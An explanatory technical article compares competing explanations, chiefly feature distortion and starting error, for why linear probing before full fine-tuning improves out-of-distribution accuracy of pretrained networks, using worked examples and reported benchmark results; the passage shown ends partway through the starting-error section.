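# Why linear probing before full fine-tuning improves robustness: the competing explanations

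## What linear probing before fine-tuning does, and what needs explaining

Linear probing then fine-tuning (LP-FT) is a two-stage method for adapting a pretrained neural network, one that has already learned from a large body of data, to a new task. The first stage trains only a new output layer added to the network, and the second trains the whole network. Practitioners had used this order for years when Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) reported in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* that it also makes networks more accurate on data unlike the data used for fine-tuning. Researchers still disagree about why.

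### The method in one case

One example is a ResNet-50, an image network with fifty layers, that has been pretrained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs. The new task is to sort the small pictures in the CIFAR-10 dataset into ten categories, such as dog, cat and airplane. All the layers before the last one form the backbone, which turns a picture into a list of 2,048 numbers called its features. A new last layer, the head, replaces the one from pretraining. For each category, the head multiplies the features by a set of weights and adds up the results. A standard formula then turns the ten sums into probabilities. The head has about 20,000 weights, compared with more than 23 million in the backbone.

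There are three ways to train this network on CIFAR-10. Linear probing (LP) trains the head and leaves the backbone frozen. Because the features stay fixed, this is logistic regression, which is quick to fit and avoids the suboptimal local minima that complicate deep network training. Full fine-tuning (FT) trains the backbone and head together, starting the head from random weights or zeros. LP-FT runs linear probing first, then trains the backbone and head together, starting from the head that probing produced.

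In-distribution (ID) accuracy is the share of correct answers on new pictures from the same source as the training pictures, here the CIFAR-10 test set. Out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is the same share on pictures from a different source. Kumar and colleagues used STL, a separate collection with almost the same categories, and left out its monkey pictures because CIFAR-10 has no monkey category. Unless qualified, robustness means OOD accuracy, though the word can also refer to performance on corrupted pictures or pictures an attacker has manipulated.

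Full fine-tuning reached 97.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 82.4% on STL. Linear probing was much worse on CIFAR-10, at 91.8%, but better on STL, at 85.1%. LP-FT was the most accurate on both, at 97.5% and 90.7%.

FT and LP-FT are practically tied on CIFAR-10 but eight points apart on STL, which is odd because the two procedures are so similar. Both minimise the same training error over the same weights. They differ in the starting point of one small layer and, in practice, the learning rate (the size of the training steps). A network with millions of weights can fit its training set in many different ways, and the starting point evidently affects which of them training reaches. Better accuracy on CIFAR-10 doesn't explain the gap. When Kumar and colleagues compared earlier checkpoints at which both networks scored 97.2% on CIFAR-10, the LP-FT network was still ahead on STL, 90.2% to 81.8%.

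### Ten distribution shifts

The full study had six training datasets and ten OOD tests. In Living-17 and Entity-30, the OOD test keeps the training categories but changes the subtypes. Living-17's "bear" category, for example, contains black bears and sloth bears in training, and brown bears and polar bears in the OOD test. Networks trained on DomainNet sketches were tested on photographs, clip art and paintings. Networks trained on FMoW satellite images of North America were tested on images of Africa and Europe. CIFAR-10 had two OOD tests, STL and CIFAR-10.1, the second of which was collected by following CIFAR-10's original procedure as closely as possible. ImageNet had four: a close replica (ImageNetV2), artistic renditions (ImageNet-R), sketches (ImageNet-Sketch) and photographs that networks tend to misclassify (ImageNet-A).

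Kumar and colleagues chose pretrained networks to suit each task, because they expected linear probing to lose its OOD advantage wherever the pretrained features were poor. For CIFAR-10, Living-17 and Entity-30, they used a ResNet-50 pretrained with MoCo-v2 on ImageNet images without labels. For DomainNet, they used a ResNet-50 from CLIP, a model that OpenAI had trained on images paired with text from the web, and for FMoW, a ResNet-50 pretrained on satellite images. For ImageNet, they used CLIP's larger vision transformer, ViT-B/16. Their averages therefore cover only networks that already suited the task.

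They chose all settings by accuracy on held-out ID data. For FT and LP-FT, they tried six learning rates and stopped training where accuracy on that data was highest. For linear probing, they tuned the strength of a penalty on large weights. They ran each setting three times. They used the OOD data only in the final test, which matches deployment when the shift isn't known in advance.

The ImageNet runs were less controlled. Kumar and colleagues ran each setting once, with three learning rates instead of six. LP-FT got five epochs (passes through the data) of probing and five of fine-tuning, while FT got ten of fine-tuning, so both used the same amount of compute. But FT trained on randomly cropped and flipped pictures while LP and LP-FT did not, and the second stage of LP-FT used learning rates a tenth the size of those for FT. Kumar and colleagues found that FT did even worse without the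 cropping and flipping, and they did not find the comparison particularly sensitive to learning rate, but the runs still differed in more than the order of training.

ID accuracy, in per cent, came out as follows.

| Training data | FT | LP | LP-FT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 97.3 | 91.8 | 97.5 |
| Entity-30 | 93.6 | 90.6 | 93.7 |
| Living-17 | 97.1 | 96.5 | 97.8 |
| DomainNet (sketches) | 84.5 | 89.4 | 91.6 |
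| FMoW (North America) | 56.5 | 49.1 | 51.8 |
| ImageNet | 81.7 | 79.7 | 81.7 |
| Average | 85.1 | 82.9 | 85.7 |

On OOD data the order of FT and LP reverses. (The LP-FT figure for the four ImageNet tests follows from the overall average.)

| OOD test | FT | LP | LP-FT |
|---|---|---|---|
| STL | 82.4 | 85.1 | 90.7 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 92.3 | 82.7 | 93.5 |
| Entity-30 | 60.7 | 63.2 | 62.3 |
| Living-17 | 77.8 | 82.2 | 82.6 |
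| DomainNet | 55.5 | 79.7 | 80.7 |
| FMoW | 32.0 | 36.6 | 36.8 |
| Four ImageNet tests, mean | 48.1 | 58.1 | 60.6 |
| Average of all ten | 59.3 | 66.2 | 68.9 |

The averages hide large differences between datasets. DomainNet supplies about a quarter of LP-FT's lead over FT, and without it the gap falls from 9.6 points to about 7.9. FT also does badly on DomainNet's in-distribution data, possibly because the training set has only some 20,000 images, so DomainNet is not a clear example of a network that learns its task well and then fails on shifted data. FT beats LP on only two of the ten tests: CIFAR-10.1, where the shift is tiny and FT leads by almost ten points, and ImageNetV2, where it leads 71.5% to 69.7%.

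LP-FT has a lower mean OOD accuracy than LP only on Entity-30, at 62.3% against 63.2%. The uncertainty over three runs is about a point either way, and Kumar and colleagues count the result as a match. The two methods are also within about a point of each other on Living-17, DomainNet and FMoW. LP-FT beats FT on every test, but its lead over LP comes mostly from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

### Where the recipe came from

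The two-step order is at least eight years older than the robustness result. *Bird Species Categorization Using Pose Normalized Deep Convolutional Nets* (Branson, Van Horn and colleagues, 2014) used it to train a network to classify 200 bird species. The usual practice was to attach a random output layer and train it at ten times the learning rate of the pretrained layers. Branson, Van Horn and colleagues trained the new layer by itself first, then the whole network at a single rate, and said they knew of no earlier work that had tried this. Over five trials, this raised accuracy from 55.1% to 57.0% on whole pictures and from 76.9% to 78.6% on crops of the bird's head. The test pictures came from the same dataset as the training pictures, so the gain was in ID accuracy. *Bilinear CNNs for Fine-grained Visual Recognition* (Lin and colleagues, 2015) adopted the same two steps.

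Roboticists used a similar method for a different reason. In *End-to-End Training of Deep Visuomotor Policies*, Levine, Finn and colleagues (2015) trained networks to turn camera images into motor commands for a robot arm. The visual layers were pretrained and the upper layers were new. They found that training the upper layers first kept the visual layers from forgetting useful features while the untrained upper layers were producing very large errors. By 2020 this was standard advice. *Transfer learning & fine-tuning* (fchollet, 2020), a guide for users of the Keras software library, called it critical to train the new layers to convergence before unfreezing the rest, because random layers cause large updates that "will destroy your pre-trained features".

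One of these earlier studies, *Partial transfusion* (Kanavati and Tsuneki, 2021), included shifted data. It used the two-step order on medical images, and for one dataset of tissue slides it trained on slides from one hospital and tested on slides from three others. But it never ran full fine-tuning from a random head, so its results cannot show what the order contributed.

Kumar and colleagues added that comparison, along with a theorem about a simplified network and measurements of how far features move. Later papers routinely refer to LP-FT. *BIRD* (2025) uses it as a baseline for transferring robustness from one model to another, and *FACT* (2026) lists it among the standard fine-tuning strategies.

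### What an explanation has to cover

Linear probing can beat full fine-tuning on OOD data, even though full fine-tuning could in principle reach the same solution by leaving the backbone unchanged. The extra freedom of full fine-tuning must therefore hurt OOD performance in some way. Yet LP-FT can beat both methods, and it also changes the backbone. On STL, its fine-tuning stage added more than five points to the linear probing result, so an explanation can't assume that every change to the backbone hurts.

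The pattern also depends on the pretrained features and on the size of the shift. Kumar and colleagues repeated the Living-17 experiment with an older backbone, MoCo-v1, which is about ten points less accurate on ImageNet. Both methods did worse, and full fine-tuning now beat linear probing on OOD data, 71% to 66%. Full fine-tuning also beats probing on CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, where the new data closely resemble the old.

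The size of the benefit also varies, even on one dataset. On Living-17, the OOD scores with CLIP's ResNet-50 were 67.3% for FT, 78.6% for LP and 77.0% for LP-FT. With CLIP's vision transformer they were 81.5%, 87.6% and 86.1%. In both cases LP-FT closed most of the gap between FT and LP but still scored below LP. LP-FT does not always beat FT either. *A Closer Look at Model Adaptation Using Feature Distortion and Simplicity Bias* (Trivedi, Koutra and Thiagarajan, 2023) later found FT ahead on one of two OOD tests after training on CIFAR-10.

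### Five explanations

Three measurable quantities recur in the proposed explanations. The first, feature change, is how far the backbone's output for an image moves during fine-tuning. Researchers run the same image through the network before and after fine-tuning, then measure the distance or angle between the two outputs. To compare many images at once, they often use centered kernel alignment (CKA), a similarity score that equals 1 when the two sets of features differ at most by rotation and scale.

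The head norm is the overall size of the head's weights. Doubling every weight doesn't change which category scores highest, but it pushes the probabilities toward 0 and 1, so a larger head norm makes the network more confident. Calibration is how closely that confidence matches the network's accuracy. When a well-calibrated network labels pictures with 80% confidence, about 80% of those labels are correct.

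Kumar and colleagues attribute the benefit of LP-FT to less feature distortion. They argue that full fine-tuning from a random head changes the features of images similar to the training images more than those of other images, so that one head no longer suits both. Ren, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *How to Prepare Your Task Head for Finetuning*, focus on the starting error, which is the gap between the labels and the predicted probabilities when full fine-tuning begins. In their analysis, this error governs how far the features move, and probing reduces it beforehand. Tomihari and Sato (2024), in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, emphasize the norm of the head, because it grows more in probing than in full fine-tuning and a larger head can fit the labels with smaller feature changes.

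Trivedi and colleagues propose simplicity bias as an explanation that complements feature distortion. Simplicity bias is the tendency of trained networks to rely on the easiest predictive feature and ignore harder ones, and in this explanation the probed head influences which features the network later uses. According to the calibration account, the two stages change how well the network's confidence matches its accuracy, and this change leads to the higher OOD accuracy.

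## The feature distortion account: a random head damages the pretrained features

Kumar and colleagues argue that full fine-tuning distorts features because it changes the backbone while it is still correcting a bad head. If linear probing corrects the head first, the backbone needs little change. They proved parts of this argument for a two-layer linear network, then looked for signs of it in real networks.

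### A linear network

In this model an input x is a list of d numbers. The backbone is a matrix B that turns x into k features, written Bx, and the head is a list v of k weights. The prediction is a single number,

f(x) = v·Bx,

and the training loss is the sum of squared differences between predictions and labels.

Kumar and colleagues assume that the correct label is v⋆·B⋆x for every input, ID or OOD. A single head on a single set of features would therefore be right everywhere, so any OOD error must come from training. They also assume that pretraining has produced a backbone B₀ close to the ideal B⋆. The training inputs cover only some of the possible directions. As an example, they suggest inputs with 10,000 dimensions, training data that span 5,000 of them, and 100 features. OOD inputs include directions that no training input has, so a network can fit the training set perfectly and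 still be wrong on OOD inputs.

Training follows gradient flow, which is gradient descent with vanishingly small steps. Let eᵢ be the current error on training example i, that is, the prediction minus the label. The head and the backbone then change at the rates

dv/dt = −2 Σ eᵢ Bxᵢ

dB/dt = −2 Σ eᵢ v xᵢᵀ

where the sums run over the training examples. Multiplying the second line by some other input z gives the rate at which the features of z move:

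d(Bz)/dt = −2 Σ eᵢ (xᵢ·z) v

The term xᵢ·z measures how much z overlaps with training input i. If z is orthogonal to all the training inputs, every overlap is zero and training never changes the features of z. For inputs that do overlap with the training data, training generally pushes their features along the direction of the head. This uneven movement is called feature distortion. The prediction for an orthogonal z can still change because the head changes, but the head's updates depend only on errors on the training inputs.

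The head and backbone also can't change independently. Differentiating with the two rates above shows that vvᵀ and BBᵀ both change at the rate −2 Σ eᵢ (Bxᵢvᵀ + vxᵢᵀBᵀ), so vvᵀ − BBᵀ stays constant throughout full fine-tuning. The squared size of the head and the squared size of the backbone therefore grow or shrink by equal amounts. If the head has to grow a lot during fine-tuning, the backbone has to grow with it.

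### A worked example with two inputs and one feature

Suppose the true weights are (1, 1), so the correct label is the sum of the two input numbers. The pretrained backbone has a single feature with weights (1, 1)/√2, or about (0.707, 0.707). This feature points in the same direction as the true weights and only needs scaling. There is one training example, the input (1, 0) with label 1. The OOD test is the input (0, 1), whose correct label is also 1.

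Linear probing keeps the backbone fixed. The training input has a feature of 0.707, so the head must be √2 to produce 1. The same head also predicts 1 for (0, 1). It recovers the true weights, so it has no error on any input.

Now take full fine-tuning from a head of zero, and write the backbone weights as b₁ and b₂. The training input has a zero in its second position, so b₂ stays at 0.707. Training stops when v·b₁ = 1. The conserved quantity is v² − b₁² − b₂², and since b₂ is fixed, v² − b₁² must keep its starting value of −1/2. Substituting b₁ = 1/v gives

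v⁴ + v²/2 − 1 = 0

so v² = (√17 − 1)/4 ≈ 0.781. The head ends at about 0.884 and b₁ at about 1.132. The prediction for (0, 1) is then 0.884 × 0.707, or about 0.625 instead of 1.

Full fine-tuning raised the prediction for the training input, (1, 0), from 0 to 1 by changing both the backbone and the head. The backbone's feature for (1, 0) became 1.6 times larger, so a smaller head was enough. The feature for (0, 1) did not grow, so the head is too small for that input by the same factor.

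Stopping early wouldn't help, because the head rises steadily from 0 to 0.884 and the prediction for (0, 1) is below 0.625 at every earlier point. LP-FT starts its second stage with no training error, so every gradient is zero and neither the head nor the features change.

Other starting heads lead to other errors, which the same equation gives.

| Procedure | Final head | Final backbone | Prediction for (1, 0) | Prediction for (0, 1) |
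|---|---|---|---|---|
| LP | 1.414 | (0.707, 0.707) | 1 | 1 |
| LP-FT | 1.414 | (0.707, 0.707) | 1 | 1 |
| FT from a head of 0 | 0.884 | (1.132, 0.707) | 1 | 0.625 |
| FT from a head of 2 | 1.941 | (0.515, 0.707) | 1 | 1.372 |
| FT from a head of −1.414 | −1.414 | (−0.707, 0.707) | 1 | −1 |

If the head starts too large, training shrinks the first feature weight, and the prediction for (0, 1) comes out too high. A head with the wrong sign does the most damage, because training flips the sign of the first feature weight to compensate but can't flip the second.

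### The general theorem

Theorem 3.3 of Kumar and colleagues extends this to any number of dimensions. It gives a minimum OOD error that holds at every moment of full fine-tuning. Write E for the expected squared error on OOD data and w⋆ for the true weights, B⋆ᵀv⋆. Then

√E ≥ √s · [ (c/√k) · min(φ, φ²/‖w⋆‖) / (1 + ‖w⋆‖)² − ε ]

Four quantities in the formula need explaining:

- φ is the head alignment error, defined by φ² = |(v₀·v⋆)² − (v⋆·v⋆)²|, where v₀ is the starting head. It is zero if the head starts at v⋆, and large if the head starts at zero.
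- c describes the angle between the pretrained features and the unseen directions. Each direction that the features respond to lies partly inside the span of the training data and partly outside it. The smallest outside part, for directions of length 1, is c. Formally, it is the cosine of the largest principal angle between the two spaces, and the theorem requires it to be above zero.
- ε is the error in the pretrained features, meaning the distance between B₀ and B⋆ after rotating one to match the other as well as possible.
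- s measures how much the OOD data vary in the direction where they vary least.

The right-hand side is positive when the features are good (small ε), the head is badly aligned (large φ) and the OOD data reach unseen directions. Full fine-tuning then can't avoid the error. In the worked example, starting from a zero head, c is 0.707, φ is 2 and ε is 0. If OOD inputs vary equally in all directions, with s = 1, the formula gives a minimum of about 0.24 for √E, and the actual value at the end of training is 0.375.

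The proof is by contrapositive. Suppose the OOD error were very small at some moment. The features of inputs orthogonal to the training data haven't moved, so they are still close to the ideal ones, and accurate predictions for those inputs require a head close to v⋆. (The condition on c ensures that these inputs together use every feature.) Since the head is close to v⋆ and the predictions are accurate everywhere, the backbone must also give v⋆ nearly the same combined weights as it did before training. Multiplying the conserved quantity by v⋆ on both sides then shows that (v₀·v⋆)² must have been close to (v⋆·v⋆)² from the start, so φ was small. Therefore, if φ was large, the OOD error can never have been very small.

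Kumar and colleagues proved that a head drawn from a normal distribution is unlikely to have an alignment error φ close to zero, whatever the variance. So choosing a better scale for the random weights doesn't solve the problem.

The theorem has some limitations. Its proof drops constant factors, so it shows how the error depends on each quantity better than it shows the error's size. It guarantees errors in only some unseen directions, though Kumar and colleagues conjecture that there are errors in all of them. φ is also an unreliable measure of the damage. Because φ compares squares, it is 0 for the head of −1.414 in the table, yet that head produces the largest error.

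As the pretrained features approach the ideal ones, the ratio of linear probing's OOD error to full fine-tuning's goes to zero (Theorem 3.5). This requires the training data to cover all the features, since otherwise probing couldn't learn the right head. Full fine-tuning does better on ID data, because if the pretrained features are even slightly wrong, no head can fit the labels exactly, whereas full fine-tuning can adjust the features until one does (Proposition 3.6). These results match the experiments, where full fine-tuning usually did better on ID data and linear probing on OOD data.

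### What the theory proves about LP-FT

The theory is much more limited for LP-FT itself. Proposition 3.7 assumes perfect pretrained features, meaning that B₀ equals B⋆ up to a rotation. Under this assumption and the same conditions on the angles, full fine-tuning from a random head has nonzero OOD error throughout training, while LP-FT has none.

But with perfect features, linear probing alone already has no OOD error. It finds v⋆, which makes the training error zero, so the second stage of LP-FT changes nothing. The proposition therefore shows that a good head prevents distortion, but not that fine-tuning after probing improves on probing alone. Kumar and colleagues describe it as a first-cut result, and their slides on the paper call the LP-FT analysis "very toy". For imperfect features, they could prove a lower bound on the error of full fine-tuning, but not the upper bound on LP-FT's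 error that a guarantee would require.

A small calculation suggests what happens when the features are imperfect. It adds a third input dimension, and the true weights are (1, 1, 1). The pretrained feature has weights proportional to (5, 4, 5), scaled to length 1, so it gives too little weight to the second input. The training examples are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), both labelled 1, and the OOD test example is (0, 0, 1).

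| Procedure | Prediction for (1, 0, 0) | Prediction for (0, 1, 0) | Prediction for (0, 0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LP | 1.10 | 0.88 | 1.10 |
| FT from a head of 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.66 |
| LP-FT | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.10 |

LP-FT removes the errors that probing left on the training inputs, and the OOD prediction barely changes because the head has already converged during probing. The remaining error is in the relative size of the first two feature weights, which the backbone can correct with the head hardly changing. So LP-FT gets the ID accuracy of full fine-tuning and the OOD accuracy of linear probing. This is roughly what Kumar and colleagues found on Living-17, DomainNet and FMoW, except that full fine-tuning still had higher ID accuracy on FMoW.

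The linear model doesn't predict that linear probing followed by fine-tuning will get better OOD accuracy than linear probing alone, but on STL it was more than five points better. The model could produce such a gain only if the OOD inputs overlapped with the training data, so that the corrected features helped there too. That is plausible for STL, which has the same kinds of objects as CIFAR-10. But it would mean fine-tuning helps because some feature changes carry over to OOD images, which the theorems don't cover.

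### Tests on real networks

Kumar and colleagues measured feature change on Living-17 by running each image through the ResNet-50 before and after training and taking the Euclidean distance between the two sets of features.

| Procedure | Average distance, ID images | Average distance, OOD images |
|---|---|---|
| FT | 0.0188 | 0.0167 |
| LP-FT | 0.0011 | 0.0009 |

LP-FT moved the features about one-seventeenth as far as full fine-tuning did, with an uncertainty of about 0.0001 in each measurement. Across all their datasets, Kumar and colleagues found that LP-FT moved the features ten to a hundred times less. This supports the claim that the backbone needs to change less when the head is already trained.

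The support for uneven movement is much weaker. Full fine-tuning moved ID features only about 13% further than OOD features, though the difference is far outside the margin of error. In the linear model, features in unseen directions don't move at all. Some OOD movement is expected here, because brown bears look a lot like black bears, and features of inputs that overlap with the training data should move too. Still, if both sets of features move nearly the same distance, it isn't obvious that the mismatch between them reduces full fine-tuning's OOD accuracy.

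The average distances in the table don't show whether one head can still suit both groups of features, because they don't include direction. Two groups that move equally far may still suit the same head if they move in the same direction, but may not if their directions differ.

Even with this damage, full fine-tuning on Living-17 did much better on OOD images than training from scratch. Kumar and colleagues report OOD accuracy of 58.2% for training from scratch, about 78% for full fine-tuning and about 82% for linear probing. Full fine-tuning therefore kept around four-fifths of the OOD gain that linear probing got from pretraining.

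The theorem's minimum error for full fine-tuning applies at every moment of training. This implies that early stopping should not bring its OOD accuracy up to that of linear probing, as it would if the only problem were training for too long. Kumar and colleagues also tested this, choosing each method's stopping point and learning rate according to OOD test accuracy. Averaged over the datasets, full fine-tuning improved from 59.3% to 61.3% and linear probing from 66.2% to 67.1%, which narrowed the gap from 6.9 points to 5.8.

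This is good evidence against ordinary overfitting as the main cause. It is less useful for choosing between feature distortion and its rivals, because any explanation in which a random head does its harm early in training would predict the same result. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the early steps matter most. On Living-17, LP-FT also did better than fine-tuning with a penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights. They suggest that the random head sends the weights to a different region at the start of training, and that the penalty doesn't bring them back.

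The last test varied the quality of the pretrained features. When the weaker MoCo-v1 backbone replaced MoCo-v2, full fine-tuning overtook linear probing on the OOD images of Living-17. The switch lowered OOD accuracy by about 16 points for linear probing and about 7 for full fine-tuning. ID accuracy fell from 96.5% to 92% for linear probing, but only from 97.1% to 96% for full fine-tuning.

The reversal fits the account, because distortion matters only if the pretrained features are good to begin with, but it doesn't follow from Theorem 3.3. When ε is large, the theorem's lower bound is negative, so it can't be used to predict which method wins. Kumar and colleagues would have preferred a bound that rose as the features got worse, but they couldn't rule out that errors from pretraining and fine-tuning cancel. A simpler interpretation of the reversal is that linear probing should suffer most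 from poor features because it depends entirely on them, whether or not full fine-tuning distorts anything.

### Private fine-tuning and ReLU networks

The theorems above cover only linear networks, and most of the evidence concerns OOD data. *Characterizing the Training Dynamics of Private Fine-Tuning with Langevin Diffusion* (Ke, Hou et al., 2025) extends the account in both respects. It studies differentially private training, which limits how much any single training example can influence the finished model. The usual method caps the size of each example's gradient and adds random noise before every update. The paper models this as a Langevin diffusion, which is gradient flow with continuous random noise, but omits the cap.

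Ke and colleagues studied two-layer networks with ReLU activations, which replace negative values with zero. As in the linear case, they traced feature distortion to the mismatch between the pretrained backbone and the random head, and they proved that probing first can reduce it. They also derived upper and lower bounds on the training loss of linear probing and full fine-tuning, but these bounds rely on an approximation, so they are less certain than the theorems for the linear case. They report that their experiments on real datasets and networks were consistent with the theory.

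An earlier version of the work, *On the Convergence of Differentially-Private Fine-tuning* (Ke, Hou and colleagues, 2024), analysed linear networks and reported detailed accuracy results. Ke and colleagues fine-tuned five kinds of network with different amounts of noise. Each run lasted ten epochs, and LP-FT spent five on each stage. These are the ID accuracies, in per cent, for a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10.

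| Noise scale | LP | LP-FT | FT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.4 | 95.5 | 96.8 |
| 0.1 | 61.3 | 69.6 | 69.9 |
| 0.3 | 61.1 | 66.1 | 53.3 |
| 0.5 | 61.1 | 60.8 | 40.7 |
| 1.0 | 60.4 | 59.8 | 30.9 |

Full fine-tuning did best with little or no noise, LP-FT with a moderate amount, and linear probing with a lot. The other networks mostly showed the same pattern. One exception was a small vision transformer, where LP-FT was slightly ahead even without noise (96.8% against 96.2%).

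These accuracies are weak evidence about distortion, because noise alone could produce the pattern. Private training adds noise to every weight it updates, and full fine-tuning of a ResNet-50 updates about a thousand times as many weights as linear probing. Likewise, in the 2024 bounds, once training has settled, the noise term grows with the number of features for linear probing and with the much larger number of input dimensions for full fine-tuning. Since both are upper bounds, comparing them can't prove which method is better, as Ke and colleagues acknowledge.

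Noise also affects the conserved quantity that ties the head to the backbone. With equal noise on all weights, the average of vvᵀ − BBᵀ drifts steadily, because the backbone has more weights and so receives more noise in total. To prevent this drift, Ke and colleagues gave the head proportionally more noise in their model. They justified this by showing that, at the start of fine-tuning, the head's gradient is more sensitive than the backbone's to a change in the training data. In their experiments, they used the ordinary method, which applies the same noise to all weights.

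Theorem 3.3 may also help explain why LP-FT can improve ID accuracy without privacy noise. The theorem requires only that the test data include some directions outside the span of the training data, and Kumar and colleagues point out that this can happen with ID data too when there are very few training examples. Perhaps this contributed to LP-FT's seven-point lead over full fine-tuning on DomainNet's ID images, although 20,000 training images may well cover the directions that matter.

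### Predictions that set the account apart

Most explanations of LP-FT predict that a trained head will reduce feature change. The distortion account is distinctive in attributing the harm to uneven change. If fine-tuning rotated or rescaled all the features in the same way, a single head could still suit every image. Two networks with the same average feature change could therefore differ greatly in OOD accuracy, and the more robust network should be the one whose ID and OOD features still work with the same head.

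In the worked example, starting from a head of 2 changes the first feature weight by 0.19, compared with 0.42 for a head of 0, but the OOD error is about 0.37 in both cases. On this account, a head can be too large as well as too small, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that larger heads are better because they need smaller feature changes. However, the example uses squared error, and an oversized head may do less harm in classification, where scale alone doesn't change the chosen category.

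Replacing only the head should also undo much of the damage. After full fine-tuning in the example, the input (0, 1) still has its pretrained feature of 0.707, so a new head of 1.414 would give the right answer. In a real network, one could freeze the fine-tuned backbone and train a new head on labelled OOD images. If distortion is the problem, accuracy on those images should recover to about the level of a probe trained on them with the original backbone. If it stays well below that level, fine-tuning has destroyed useful information in the OOD features, and the mismatch with the head explains only part of the lost accuracy.

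The method used to get a good head shouldn't matter either. Kumar and colleagues suggest that for CLIP, one could skip probing and start from the zero-shot classifier, a head built from text descriptions of the categories. This head has never been fitted to the training labels, but it should still protect the features if it points in roughly the right direction.

Finally, the advantage of linear probing over full fine-tuning on distant OOD data should grow as pretraining improves, because better features need less correction and distorting them does more harm. LP-FT should keep that advantage through its full fine-tuning stage, since starting from a well-aligned head means the features change only slightly.

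## The starting-error account: a trained head leaves less error to correct

In the distortion account, a random head does damage because it is badly aligned with the features. Ren and colleagues base their explanation on the fact that a random head also gets most training examples wrong. Errors on the training examples drive every change to the backbone, so there is less to correct in the backbone when the head already fits those examples. Their analysis also implies that probing can go on too long, because in some networks the features need to change.

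### How one training step moves the features

Write h(x) for the features of an input x, and V for the head, which is now a matrix with one row of weights per category. For training example i, the head computes the scores Vh(xᵢ), and the softmax formula turns them into a list of predicted probabilities, pᵢ. The label yᵢ is a list of the same length, with a 1 for the correct category and 0 everywhere else. Under cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, the derivative of the loss with respect to the scores is pᵢ − yᵢ. The rest follows from the chain rule:

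1. The scores depend on the features through V, so the loss on example i falls fastest when its features move in the direction Vᵀ(yᵢ − pᵢ).
2. The features depend on the backbone's weights. Let J(x) be the matrix of derivatives of each feature of x with respect to each of those weights. One step of gradient descent on N examples, with learning rate η, changes the weights by (η/N) Σ J(xᵢ)ᵀVᵀ(yᵢ − pᵢ).
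3. This change in the weights moves the features of any input x by approximately J(x) times the same amount.

Writing K(x, xᵢ) for J(x)J(xᵢ)ᵀ gives the feature update equation:

Δh(x) ≈ (η/N) Σ K(x, xᵢ) Vᵀ (yᵢ − pᵢ)

The approximation leaves out terms of order η². Tomihari and Sato derived the same equation in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*. The equation holds for any backbone with a linear head, and x can be an ID or an OOD input.

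The learning rate η multiplies every other factor in the feature update. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) reports that higher rates moved the features of a small language model, OLMo-1 1B, further from their pretrained values, even though the training loss was similar at every rate. The second stage of LP-FT often uses a lower rate than ordinary full fine-tuning, which reduces feature change regardless of the initial head.

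The kernel K(x, xᵢ), the neural tangent kernel (NTK) of the backbone, measures how strongly a training step on xᵢ affects the features of x. For a linear backbone, it is the overlap x·xᵢ from the distortion account. Ren and colleagues assume that the kernel changes slowly during fine-tuning. They tested this on 2,500 pairs of inputs, and the kernel changed much more slowly in a pretrained backbone than in a random one. *Where You Backpropagate Matters* (2026) adds support from the language model LLaMA 3-8B. A related kernel kept an alignment above 0.95 with its pretrained version, where 1 means no change except in scale, though the model was fine-tuned with a memory-saving method.

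The transposed head, Vᵀ, converts errors about categories into a direction in feature space. If the network scores a picture of a cat too highly as a dog, training moves the picture's features toward the head's weights for "cat" and away from those for "dog". These directions are arbitrary when the head is random. If the head is exactly zero, the first step changes the head but not the features.

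The last factor, yᵢ − pᵢ, is the error. Suppose there are ten categories and an untrained head gives each a probability of 10%. The error then has a length of 0.95. If a probed head gives the correct category 90% and spreads the rest evenly, the length is 0.11, about a ninth as long. A head that is confident and wrong can leave a larger error than an untrained one, with a length of up to 1.41.

### Energy and direction

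Ren and colleagues call the last factor the "energy" available for changing the features. Its average length over the training examples at the start of full fine-tuning is the average initial energy, which is the starting error in the terms used here. Proposition 1 of their paper uses it to limit feature change:

average distance the features move ≤ c × average initial energy

The proof sums the feature updates over all T steps of training. It replaces the kernel and the head with upper limits on their sizes, C₁ and C₂, and assumes that the average error never rises above its starting value. The constant c is then η·C₁·C₂·T.

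Ren and colleagues call the bound loose. It grows with every training step, even when steps in opposite directions cancel out. It is also consistent with a large starting error producing only a small feature change. And c is not really constant when the length of probing varies, because C₂ is an upper limit on the head norm, which grows during probing. The head-norm account starts from this last point.

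The direction of the early updates matters too. When Ren and colleagues skipped probing, the head changed a great deal at the start of full fine-tuning while its norm stayed about the same, so its direction must have changed. As a result, the features were updated in inconsistent directions. After 1,024 epochs of probing, the head's direction barely changed. A random head therefore causes both large errors and inconsistent update directions, and varying the length of probing changes both.

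The starting error is computed on the training examples, so at the first step it is the same whichever input's features we measure. Reducing it should therefore reduce ID and OOD feature movement by similar factors, which the distance measurements on Living-17 can test. Kumar and colleagues found that LP-FT reduced movement by a factor of about 17 for ID images and 19 for OOD images, a difference within measurement error. Features of the two groups still moved by different amounts, but the gap was much smaller.

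### What longer probing does to the features

Proposition 2 covers the two-layer linear model from the distortion account, using an NTK approximation that treats the network as linear in its weights near their starting values. As probing continues, the starting predictions rise from zero toward the labels. The distance between the old and new features falls steadily, while the norm of the new features and their dot product with the old ones rise and then fall.

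The dot product explains the rise and fall. For a single training example with label Y and starting prediction q, fine-tuning adds to the dot product an amount proportional to q(Y − q), which is zero at q = 0 and q = Y and largest halfway between. The norm is largest at some q between 0 and Y/2. Ren and colleagues concluded that a fairly long but unfinished probe leads to "mild" adaptation, in which the feature vectors get longer without changing direction much. They expect this to separate overlapping categories while keeping most of the pretrained structure.

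The proof treats the kernel as fixed while q varies, although the kernel depends on the starting head. At a head of exactly zero the approximation fails completely, because the linearised backbone has no gradient and never moves. The earlier example with two inputs and one feature can be solved without the approximation, and partly probed heads give these results:

| Starting head | Starting prediction for (1, 0) | Final feature of (1, 0) | Distance moved | Final prediction for (0, 1) |
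|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.13 | 0.42 | 0.62 |
| 0.71 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.18 | 0.80 |
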